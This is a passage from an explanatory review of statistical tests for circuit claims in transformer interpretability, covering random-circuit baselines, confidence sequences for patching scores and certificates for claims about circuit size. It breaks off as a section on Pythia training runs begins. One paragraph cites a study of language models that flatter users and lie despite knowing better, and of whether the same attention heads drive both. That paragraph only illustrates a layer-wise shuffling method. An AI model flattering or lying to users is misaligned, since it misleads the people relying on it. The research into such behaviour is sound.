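Two of the six circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the right circuit is known by construction. Tracr-R reverses a sequence, and Tracr-P computes the proportion of a given symbol. The Induction circuit, in a two-layer model, completes repeated patterns, such as by adding "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The Docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. IOI and Greater-Than are circuits in GPT-2 small. Greater-Than completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

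| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts where it outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality | Size of random circuits it beats, as a share of the model | Knock-out worse than for random edges outside it | Knock-out worse than for random edges anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-P | Pass (always ties) | Pass (1.000) | Pass | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
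| Tracr-R | Pass (always ties) | Pass (1.000) | Pass | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail (0.03) | Pass (0.669) | Pass | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | Fail (0.24) | Fail (0.01) | Fail | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Greater-Than | Fail (0.07) | Fail (0.000) | Fail | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | Fail (0.10) | Fail (0.01) | Disputed | 30% | Yes | No |

The caption of the paper's main results table wrongly states that a tick means the test rejected the null hypothesis. A tick must mean a pass, because Induction has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, and the appendix counts retaining the null as a pass. The main text also calls the Docstring circuit minimal, but the appendix lists only Induction and the Tracr circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of Docstring's edges stand out from the useless ones.

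The Tracr results support the tests less than they appear to. The Tracr circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, because circuit and model always tie and the test cannot run. On circuits from trained models, the tests had enough power to reject most of the time, so missed faults are mainly a concern for the few passes. For example, the induction circuit's pass on the independence test is based on 40 text sequences.

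The minimality test produced the most useful finding. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the published circuits one at a time, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose at some steps and fell at others, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

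In sufficiency tests, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, but large circuits have an advantage in this comparison. If a random circuit includes each edge independently with probability 0.9, it will contain all of a 10-edge circuit 35% of the time, but all of a 200-edge circuit less than once in a billion draws. If all the edges matter, hardly any random circuit can match the 200-edge candidate, regardless of how well it was chosen from among other large circuits. Shi and colleagues therefore compare how often a random circuit matches the candidate with how often it contains the candidate. If the behaviour depends on exactly that circuit, the two rates should agree. They agreed better for Induction than for Docstring, although both circuits beat random circuits of the same size.

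In the knock-out tests with token replacement, knocking out the whole model surprisingly did less damage on IOI and Greater-Than than knocking out the circuit alone. The effect disappeared when the tests used zeros instead of activations from the altered prompt. Token replacement may produce the effect because replacing every activation gives the model's ordinary answer to the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes signals from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that knock-out damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly under token replacement.

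### How much it means to beat a random circuit

These tests are useful because a raw faithfulness score doesn't show whether a circuit does better than chance. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that randomly constructed circuits have a faithfulness of about 0.1 to 0.2 on two question-answering benchmarks, so a circuit that scores 0.2 there is no better than a random one. The right baseline varies with the task and the model, and drawing random circuits measures it directly. The sufficiency test only counts how often the circuit beats a random one, so its error rate is exact for any distribution of scores. It also doesn't need a search through subsets, and the software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field needs several kinds of explicit null hypotheses, including networks with randomised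 weights, and calls this work the closest existing version of the testing it recommends.

Later studies have mostly used the simple version of the test, which compares the circuit with a random circuit of the same size. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement-learning agents to find circuits, uses this comparison to check that the choice of edges matters, not just their number. Its other two checks are knocking out the circuit and looking for components that human researchers had already identified.

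A circuit can meet this threshold without being the right one. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a 16-head transformer that recognises the sprays of particles left by top quarks. Its proposed six-head circuit scores 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of 200 random six-head subsets, 8 did as well or better. Under the sufficiency test, 192 wins in 200 is strong evidence that the circuit beats 90% of random subsets (p ≈ 0.001) but weak evidence that it beats 95% (p ≈ 0.33). There are 8,008 possible six-head subsets, so if the sample is representative, around 320 of them score at least as well as the proposed circuit. The paper acknowledges that its circuit is not unique in this and bases part of its case on the circuit's clean interpretation, a judgement that comparing scores cannot test.

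In larger models, the top few per cent of circuits is an enormous set. GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10²⁸ subsets of 26 heads, so if a 26-head circuit beats 97% of them, up to about 10²⁷ others still do as well or better. Most of these will be minor variations on one another, but the test doesn't guarantee that.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic circuit search on a copying task in five language models, varying how common the words in the prompts were, and obtained 75 circuits. Each one beat all 100 random edge sets of its own size. Circuits from the same model differed considerably in their edges, even when the search was repeated with equally common words. These differences did not seem to matter, since edges found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of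 the circuits' performance. The same test would have supported calling each of the 75 "the circuit for copying", although at most one circuit per model can be. They all passed because a search that optimises faithfulness will nearly always beat edge sets that nobody optimised.

Comparison with a random circuit also does little to separate good explanations from mediocre ones. *Circuit Condensation* retrains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then checks how often an intervention on the circuit changes the answer as predicted. The rate was 93% after retraining and 64.5% in the unmodified model, against 3% for a random set of the same size. Both circuits easily beat the random set, so beating it doesn't show how far apart they are.

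A carefully chosen, stricter reference distribution can help. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines whether the heads that matter for flattering a user also matter for lying. Important heads tend to cluster in certain layers, so two unrelated sets could overlap more than sets drawn at random from the whole network. The study therefore shuffled head labels only within each layer, 10,000 times. The overlap was still unusually high compared with the shuffles in all eight models tested this way.

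*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often the conclusion about a circuit flips when researchers vary reasonable analysis choices. When all circuit sizes were pooled, real circuits looked less stable than random ones, with flip rates of 0.73 and 0.68. But random circuits of more than 1,000 edges touched every component in the network and so could support only one conclusion, which made them look stable. Comparing circuits at a fixed size reversed the result, with flip rates of 0.27 for real circuits and 0.42 for random ones.

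Every win in these tests also depends on faithfulness ranking two circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave the full model's answer less often on new prompts. They also compared circuits made by small and large edits to the published Greater-Than circuit. Such reversals occurred in 4.4% of these pairs when activations were replaced with those from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. Reversals matter more when choosing between two good candidates than when comparing a candidate with random circuits, where the gap is normally wide. Geng and colleagues also had to run each circuit with replaced activations to decide which was better, so their measure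 is subject to the same problem. Still, an experimenter who reports a count of wins ought to check that it holds under a different replacement method.

The last difficulty is that the 5% false-positive rate accounts for the random draw of circuits but not for the choice of prompts. In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, every circuit runs on the same fixed prompts. Suppose that 100 random circuits all behave almost identically, and that the candidate is very slightly worse than they are over all possible prompts. On nearly half of all prompt samples, the candidate will still beat all 100 by chance. The test then records 100 wins and a p-value below 0.0001 for a claim that is false of prompts in general. Real random circuits vary more than this, so the risk is usually smaller, but α does not limit it. Drawing 10,000 random circuits instead of 100 would estimate the candidate's rank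 on those prompts more precisely, but would not reduce the uncertainty about its rank on other prompts.

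## Putting confidence intervals on patching effects

Confidence intervals account for chance variation in the sample of prompts, which tests against random circuits leave out. Researchers who favour them treat a patching score as an estimate of an average over a population of prompts and patches, and want each study to name that population and report how far off the estimate could be. The fullest version of this approach is Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity, a procedure that works for any patching score with a known minimum and maximum.

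Some patching papers already report intervals. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 100 prompt pairs per setting and computes 95% bands by bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples those pairs to see how much the average varies. These bands assume that the experimenter fixed the sample size beforehand. But experimenters often watch the results arrive, stop when the results look convincing, or search for failures. Asiaee's procedure is meant to stay valid in these cases.

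### Naming the average

The experimenter first writes down the quantity to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn from the input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is a patch drawn from the intervention distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the score, which must lie between 0 and 1. For IOI, $\mathcal{D}$ might be the rule that fills sentence templates with random names, and $Y$ might be the clipped recovery. If the experimenter always restores the same three heads, $\Pi$ contains only that patch. If the heads or the donor prompts vary between trials, $\Pi$ is the rule for drawing them.

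Some experiments have no population of prompts to sample from. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) compares two ways of choosing heads on prompts made of repeated symbols in four kinds of order. In three of the four, the symbol counts determine the prompt, so the paper reports the differences between the methods without intervals. Only the random order produced distinct prompts, where one method scored 0.039 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.065. Running one of the fixed prompts a thousand times would have given a very narrow interval but no information about any other prompt.

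The choice of population also affects the interval's width. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports two intervals for the same success rates. The first treats each of 1.62 million trials as a separate draw. The second resamples the ten positions the patches came from, because trials that share a position may succeed or fail together.

### A sample size fixed in advance

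Suppose the experimenter draws $n$ independent prompts and patches and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result, gives an interval that holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 2,000 prompts and α = 0.05, the half-width is √(3.69/4,000), or about 0.030. An average recovery of 0.964 would support the claim that the true average is above 0.93. The experimenter can also use the formula to choose the number of prompts in advance. A half-width of 0.01 takes about 18,400 prompts, and halving the half-width always takes four times as many.

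### Looking at the results early

This interval loses its guarantee if the experimenter checks it repeatedly and stops when it looks favourable, because each check is another chance for an unlucky run of prompts to make it miss the true value. With standard 95% normal intervals, the chance that at least one excludes the true value rises from 5% for a single check to about 19% for ten evenly spaced checks and about 37% for a hundred.

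A confidence sequence removes the problem by requiring all the intervals to hold at once. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains the difference by the position of the phrase "for every sample size". With an ordinary method, for every sample size, 95% of experiments give an interval that contains the true value. With a confidence sequence, 95% of experiments give intervals that contain the true value for every sample size, so the experimenter can stop at any point, for any reason.

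Asiaee's simplest confidence sequence divides the error allowance among the sample sizes. The interval after $n$ prompts may miss with probability

$$\alpha_n = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These allowances add up to α, so the chance of a miss at one or more sample sizes is at most α. At the 2,000th prompt the allowance is about eight in a billion, and Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of about 0.070, more than twice the 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derived several less conservative sequences whose widths also shrink to zero as data accumulate.

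### Betting against a value

Hoeffding's formula depends only on the number of prompts and the range of the scores, so the interval is as wide when every prompt gives a recovery close to 0.96 as when half the prompts give 0 and half give 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed intervals that are narrower when the scores vary little, and Asiaee adopts a version of them.

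To test whether the true average could be some value $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new score. After $n$ scores, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

where the stake $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier scores. If the true average is $m$, every bet is fair. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most α. So once the gambler has turned 1 into 20, the experimenter can rule out $m$ at the 95% level. The interval consists of the values that have not yet made their gambler rich.

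Low variance helps because large losses slow the growth of the gambler's money. Suppose the candidate value is 0.95 and the stake is ½, the largest that Asiaee's rule allows. If every score is 0.97, each bet multiplies the money by 1.01, and the gambler reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. If 97% of the scores are 1 and 3% are 0, the average is the same, but the gambler loses almost half the money on each 0 and typically needs about 650 prompts.

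Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show, for a closely related interval with a fixed sample size, that the half-width approaches

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, σ can't exceed ½, and at that value the expression equals Hoeffding's half-width. A standard deviation of 0.1 makes the interval five times narrower. Clipped recovery is well suited to this method because scores that average 0.964 and never exceed 1 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.19.

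### Recovery in GPT-2 small

Asiaee applied both kinds of confidence sequence to five IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, patching the heads' activations from clean prompts into corrupted ones. Each run used at most 2,000 prompts, stopping early if the lower limit of the 95% interval reached the target.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90 (betting) | Prompts to certify 0.90 (Hoeffding) | Prompts to certify 0.95 (betting) |
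|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | Over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | Over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

After 2,000 prompts, the interval's half-width was about 0.070 with the Hoeffding sequence and about 0.005 with betting. No circuit reached 0.95 with the Hoeffding sequence. The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the target approaches the true score, so the seven-head circuit, only 0.009 above the 0.95 target, needed more than four times as many prompts as the 13-head circuit.

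Asiaee reports that betting made certification 10 to 30 times more efficient, but the comparison is with a very cautious method. An experimenter who had committed to 2,000 prompts could have certified all five circuits above 0.90 with the plain Hoeffding interval. An interval based on the normal approximation would have had a half-width of at most about 0.009 on the same data. Asiaee accepts that such intervals can be useful when the sample is large and the experimenter commits to its size in advance. Betting gives intervals of similar width and lets the experimenter look at the results at any time.

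### The coverage check

Asiaee tested the guarantee by simulation on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The true value came from 100,000 samples, and each setting had 500 separate runs of up to 2,000 samples. In the harshest setting, the experimenter checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value.

The main text gives the coverage of the betting intervals as 0.930 to 1.000. The appendix shows that the 0.930 is for intervals with a nominal level of 90%, not the 95% used for the paper's other results, so it isn't a failure. With the same aggressive checking, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs and the 99% intervals in 99.2%. The Hoeffding sequences always contained the true value in every setting, which is another sign that they are much wider than they need to be.

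### Mild and severe interventions

The digit network also shows how much a certified score depends on the intervention distribution. It has two hidden layers of 512 units each, and Asiaee built smaller versions by keeping only some of the units in the second. To compare a smaller version with the original, the experimenter feeds both the same image, overwrites some of the retained units in each with their values from a second image, and checks whether the two networks name the same digit. Each retained unit has the same probability $p$ of being overwritten. Fidelity is the share of trials in which the networks agree.

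With 256 units kept, the results were as follows:

| How the network was shrunk | Fidelity at $p$ = 0.5 | Fidelity at $p$ = 0.1 | Samples to certify 0.90 at $p$ = 0.1 (betting) | Same (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merge units with fitted linear maps | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Keep units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

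No reduced network came near 0.90 fidelity at $p$ = 0.5, where a typical trial overwrites 128 units, but all three exceeded 0.90 at $p$ = 0.1, where it overwrites about 26. (A fourth method, which set units to zero, agreed with the original network only about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten digits.) Whether a reduced network has fidelity above 0.90 therefore depends on $p$, so the claim needs to state it. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a few intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

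The choice of score matters too, at least for severe interventions. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, three measures of disagreement gave overlapping intervals. At 0.5, counting mismatched digits gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a measure based on the full set of output probabilities gave 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap.

The figure of 64 samples also shows that the target was easy. Stakes start at zero and cannot exceed ½, so even a run with perfect scores needs 64 samples to certify 0.90 and 125 to certify 0.95. Asiaee got exactly these numbers by comparing the original network with itself.

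A confidence interval applies only to the kinds of intervention that the experimenter sampled. Kadu and colleagues tried to extend intervals from single-head patches to joint patches in the IOI circuit. They fitted a cubic model to the single-head patches and used its 95% confidence region to bound how strongly two heads could interact when patched together. In 19 of 31 runs, the measured interaction fell outside those bounds for at least one joint patch.

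### Sampling where failures are likely

An experimenter who finds a few failures may want to try more patches like the ones that failed. A plain average would then overcount them and estimate the score for a harsher population than the declared one. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each result the weight

$$w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)}$$

where $q(I)$ is the probability with which the experimenter actually drew patch $I$.

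Suppose that under $\Pi$, 90% of patches are mild and succeed 98% of the time, while 10% are severe and succeed 60% of the time. The true average is 0.942. An experimenter who draws the two kinds equally often gets a plain average of 0.79. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for mild patches and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for severe ones, and the weighted average is ½ × 1.8 × 0.98 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.942.

Weights can become very large if the experimenter rarely draws a patch that is common under $\Pi$. Asiaee prevents this by drawing a share $1-\rho$ of the patches from $\Pi$ and the remaining $\rho$ from the failure-seeking rule, so that no weight exceeds $1/(1-\rho)$. The rule may use all earlier results, but the experimenter must fix it before seeing the next score. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) had already combined weights with betting to evaluate one decision policy from data collected under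 another.

The weights keep the sampler estimating the intended quantity, but they did not make Asiaee's experiments faster. One comparison used ρ = 0.3 and five runs per method. To show that a poor reduced network had fidelity below 0.70, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 samples, a sampler that updated its failure rates after every 100 samples needed 118, and one that always favoured units with large outgoing weights needed 201. To certify a network with fidelity just above 0.90, they needed medians of 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708 samples, respectively. Asiaee still considers failure-seeking more useful for finding failures than for certifying high scores, and the updating sampler did beat ordinary sampling in three of the five runs on the first task. It had little chance to show an advantage there, because ordinary sampling usually finished before the first update.

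### Comparing two circuits on the same prompts

To compare two circuits, the experimenter should run both on the same prompts with the same patches and compute a confidence interval for the average per-prompt difference. A prompt that is hard for one circuit is often hard for the other, and subtracting one circuit's result from the other's removes that shared variation.

In Asiaee's example from the digit network, half the units were kept and $p$ = 0.5. The network with merged units disagreed with the original 3.3 percentage points less often than the network with randomly chosen units. The Hoeffding half-width for this difference was 6.7 points, so the interval included zero. The betting half-width was 1.6 points, which was small enough to establish that merging did better.

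For the IOI circuits, the separate betting intervals run from roughly 0.959 to 0.969 for three heads and from 0.967 to 0.977 for 13 heads. The slight overlap doesn't show that the two circuits are equally good. An interval on the paired difference would compare the circuits more directly, and could well exclude zero.

### What clipping changes

Clipping gives these intervals the bounded scores they require, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. If half the prompts have a recovery of 0.7 and half have 1.3, the average is 1.0 before clipping and 0.85 after it. If every prompt has a recovery of 1.5, the clipped average is 1, even though the patch overshoots the clean run by half the gap. Adding prompts narrows the interval around the clipped average but does not remove the difference between the clipped and unclipped averages.

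Overshoot is common in circuit evaluations. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the IOI circuit keeps on each prompt, and found a few values in the tens of thousands of per cent. When they replaced individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median prompt was well above 100%, so clipping would have scored at least half the prompts as exactly 1. They also found that averaging these percentages gives substantially higher results than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, which is how Wang and colleagues got 87%. Clipped recovery is an average of per-prompt ratios, so it is not directly comparable with their 87%.

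Asiaee defends clipping on the grounds that extreme values often come from patches that push the network into unnatural states. They also come from prompts with almost no gap between the clean and corrupted scores. Because recovery has this weakness, *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) uses a different main measure. Clipping limits the damage from such prompts, but it still turns a meaningless recovery of 40 into a perfect 1.

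Whether overshoot should count against a circuit depends on whether the experimenter wants a circuit that performs the task as well as possible or one that behaves as much like the full model as possible. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, therefore measures the two separately. A score clipped at the full model's value cannot distinguish these goals because a circuit that overshoots gets the same score as one that matches the model.

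Researchers have several alternatives. Li and colleagues use a score that decreases as recovery moves away from 100% in either direction, so 130% recovery scores the same as 70%. The authorship study checks only whether the patched model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, a yes-or-no score that needs no clipping. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) reports unclipped recovery after checking that no denominator is close to zero. For unclipped scores, Asiaee points to the method in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), which does not need bounds but guarantees its error rate only approximately, in large samples. An experimenter could also clip scores to a wider range, say −1 to 3, and accept a Hoeffding interval four times as wide.

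### Precise scores for different circuits

The three-head circuit and the 13-head circuit are both certified above 0.90, after 110 and 102 prompts respectively. Both certificates can be correct, because restoring either set of heads recovers more than 90% of the gap. But if a paper on each circuit claimed that "these heads are the mechanism for IOI", the two claims would contradict each other, and the intervals would support both equally well. Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem and leaves open the identification problem of "whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure of interest".

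Collecting more prompts would probably establish that 13 heads recover slightly more than three heads do, but this would be weak evidence that the 13 are the mechanism, since restoring every activation in the network would give a recovery of exactly 1. Passing the threshold also doesn't show that the choice of components mattered, because randomly chosen units in the digit network were certified above 0.90 too.

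A more precise estimate of faithfulness can increase confidence in the wrong circuit. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness sometimes ranks the worse of two circuits higher. Among the misranked pairs on the Greater-Than task, with activations replaced by zeros, the higher-ranked circuit did worse on new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points. With enough prompts, a paired comparison of faithfulness would favour that circuit with a very narrow confidence interval.

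The guarantee also does not cover a search through many candidates, which He and colleagues designed their certificates to handle. Nor does it reflect how much the circuit would change if the search used different prompts.

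## Bounding the chance of asserting a false claim about a circuit

An interval on recovery bounds the error for a fixed set of heads. But a researcher who writes "three heads are enough for IOI" has usually looked through hundreds of sets first, and the claim is about all of them, because it is true if any set of three works. He et al. therefore identify the situations in which the claim would be false and build a test that limits the chance of asserting it in each of them.

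### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate of level α is a rule for deciding, after each trial, whether to continue or to stop and assert the claim. Under every mechanism that makes the claim false, the probability that the experimenter ever asserts it must be at most α, however the experimenter chooses the trials and however long the experiment lasts. The rule cannot establish that the claim is false, so an experimenter who runs out of budget has only failed to show that it is true.

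By this definition, Asiaee's stopping rule is already a certificate for a claim about one set of heads fixed in advance. He and colleagues add certificates for claims about whole classes of sets, along with a formula for the fewest trials a claim can cost. (Their theory also covers integrated information, a proposed measure of consciousness.)

Other researchers use "certified" for different guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a circuit's components stay the same when the dataset used to find them changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties such as "this head attends to the subject" for every small perturbation of one input. Neither guarantee limits how often researchers would assert a false claim about a population of prompts.

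### The distance to the nearest false case

Take the claim that swapping one particular set of heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts, and suppose the true rate is 0.95. The nearest false case is a rate of exactly 0.9. A success is about 1.06 times as likely at the true rate as at 0.9, while a failure is only half as likely. On a logarithmic scale, each success adds 0.054 to the evidence for the claim and each failure removes 0.693. An average trial therefore adds

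$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.0167$$

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. He and colleagues use it to define the information distance from the true mechanism θ to the nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}}\; \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\bigr)$$

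Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of falsifying mechanisms, $a$ is a kind of trial (such as patching a particular set of heads), and $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of its outcomes under θ. The experimenter's plan assigns a share $w_a$ of the trials to each kind. The "inf" picks the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from the truth under that plan, and the "max" picks the best plan.

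If $D^*$ is zero, either some falsifying mechanism predicts the same results as the true one, or there are falsifying mechanisms whose predictions are arbitrarily close to those of the true one. With any certificate, the experimenter then asserts the claim with probability at most α, regardless of the number of trials.

If $D^*$ is positive, a certificate that is sure to establish the claim needs on average at least

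$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. The numerator comes from the two demands on the certificate. The experimenter must always assert the claim when it is true, but at most 5% of the time in the nearest false case, and separating the two that sharply takes an average log-evidence of at least ln 20, or about 3.0. No plan can collect more than $D^*$ per trial against all the false cases at once.

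For "success rate above 0.9" at α = 0.05, the formula gives these minimums:

| True success rate | Information distance per trial | Fewest trials on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 42 |
| 0.97 | 0.037 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 0.93 | 0.0055 | 540 |
| 0.91 | 0.00057 | 5,200 |

When the true rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them quadruples the number of trials needed. By the same argument, with a true rate of 0.91 and 1,000 trials, no certificate of level 0.05 can establish the claim more than about 41% of the time.

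He and colleagues prove that an experimenter with no prior knowledge of the mechanism can approach the minimum as α shrinks towards zero, by choosing each trial based on the results so far. At α = 0.05, their certificates usually require several times the minimum.

### One witness, or every smaller set

"At most three heads are enough" is an existential claim, so a single passing set, which He and colleagues call a witness, makes it true even if all other sets fail. The claim's information distance is that of the best set.

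One passing set would refute the claim that no smaller set is enough, so the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set, and the trials this takes add up. He and colleagues illustrate this with four sets whose true success rates are 0.75, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. At α = 0.05, showing that none of them reaches 0.9 takes on average at least 32 trials for the first, 10 for the second, 4 for the third and 2 for the last, about 48 in all. The best plan uses 68% of the trials on the set closest to the threshold. Dividing the trials equally would collect evidence at little more than a third of that speed.

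The universal claim that no set reaches 0.9 doesn't require a stricter cut-off for each set, even with thousands of sets to rule out. If the claim is false, at least one set does reach 0.9. The experimenter can assert the claim only after ruling out that set, which happens with probability at most α. The chance of asserting a false claim is therefore at most α, regardless of errors on the other sets.

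Dismissing most sets also takes little compute. If a set succeeded on 90% of prompts, it would fail on two randomly drawn prompts in a row at most 1% of the time, so the test drops any set that fails on its first two prompts.

The experimenter has to decide which sets to try on a prompt before seeing any result for that prompt. Otherwise, they might try the second set only on prompts where the first had failed. Those prompts are probably harder than average, so the second set would look worse than it is.

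### Averaging evidence over candidates

Testing an existential claim requires combining the evidence about many candidate sets, and the betting method for confidence sequences extends to this case. Each candidate set is assigned a hypothetical gambler, who bets that the set's success rate is above 0.9. If the rate is 0.9 or less, that gambler's money is not expected to grow.

Now divide one unit of money equally among $K$ gamblers. If no set passes, the total has no tendency to grow either, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The witness certificate asserts the claim when

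$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{S} E_S \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $E_S$ is the factor by which the gambler on set $S$ has multiplied the initial stake. Nobody knows in advance how far the best set lies above the threshold, so each gambler also divides the stake among many strategies. Some of these suit a rate well above 0.9, while others suit rates of 0.95, 0.925, 0.9125 and so on towards the threshold.

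If only one of the $K$ candidate sets is a witness, the stake on it must grow by a factor of $20K$ instead of 20. With 470 candidates, the log-evidence required rises from 3.0 to about 9.1, so the experimenter needs roughly three times as many trials on that set.

The candidates' evidence can instead be multiplied together. This also keeps the error rate below α, but poor candidates then lower the result. Suppose one set has evidence of 400 and three others have 0.1 each. The average is about 100, which is enough to assert the claim, while the product is 0.4. On identical trials in six language models, multiplying required between 5 and 143 times as many trials as averaging.

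The averaging formula accounts for only part of this saving. He and colleagues also gave each candidate its own confidence sequence with an error allowance of α/K, the standard correction for multiple tests. Depending on the case, that took between 0.7 and 1.5 times as many trials as the witness certificate. Most of the saving evidently comes from looking for one good set without using trials to learn about the bad ones, and an experimenter could achieve it with textbook methods.

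### Candidates proposed by a search

Equal shares work when the experimenter can list the candidates. A larger model can have 10²⁶ sets of a given size, and each set would then need about 60 extra units of log-evidence to make up for its tiny share.

The solution is to give out shares in the order in which a search proposes the sets. The $j$-th set receives

$$\omega_j = \frac{1}{j(j+1)}$$

which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The shares never add up to more than 1, however long the search continues. At α = 0.05, the first set proposed has to multiply its stake by 40 to certify the claim alone, the third by 240 and the tenth by 2,200. Even the tenth needs a log-evidence of only 7.7, so a search that ranks a good set near the top costs little, and the number of sets it never proposed has no effect.

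The search can use any method, including looking at earlier results from the same experiment, and it can propose bad candidates. The bound on the error rate still holds if the experimenter fixes a set's share when the search proposes it and counts only trials run afterwards, which excludes the results that made the set look promising. The bound also requires that the search has no access to the prompts those trials will use.

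### Tests with known answers

He and colleagues checked the error rate on GPT-2 small and the five retrained models, for which they knew the exact success rates on 2,048 prompt pairs. They drew trials at random from those pairs and compared each assertion with the exact answer.

Each false claim used a threshold either half a percentage point or two points above what the best available set achieved. With the witness certificate, no false claim was asserted in 3,600 runs of up to a million trials each. Plug-in estimates had cleared the half-point threshold 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

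In a harsher test, He and colleagues used small recurrent networks trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They set the success rates of all 42 candidate sets to exactly 0.9, so that every candidate was as close to passing as it could be while the claim remained false. With the certificate, they asserted the false claim in 1.4% of 50,000 runs, within the 5% allowed. They would have asserted it in practically every run with a plug-in estimate from 100 trials per set.

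The number of trials needed to certify a true claim varied greatly between similar networks. The five retrained models answer about 98.9% to 99.7% of IOI prompts correctly. In one, the only sufficient pair of heads succeeds on 97.5% of prompts, and the median run took 391 trials to certify "at most two heads". In another, the pair succeeds on 90.5% of prompts, and the median run took 72,728 trials.

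In GPT-2 small, the number of trials a claim needs depends mainly on how often the best set of heads succeeds, and little on the number of heads in the claim. The best set of three succeeds on 90.5% of prompts, so "at most three heads" needs at least 19,000 trials on average, and the median run took 93,916. The best set of four succeeds on 98.2% of prompts, so "at most four heads" needs a minimum of about 55 trials on average.

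Most of the certification effort thus goes to claims whose truth depends on a fraction of a percentage point. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the smallest sufficient set that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 small from three heads to four. Nothing about the network makes 0.9 a better choice than 0.95, so papers should always report the threshold with a certified circuit size.

### Ten training runs of one model

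Pythia-160m is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, like GPT-2 small. Its developers released the original training run, and nine further runs differ from it only in their random seeds. He and colleagues measured how many heads carry the IOI answer at the end of each run, using 1,000 prompt pairs and a threshold of 0.9:

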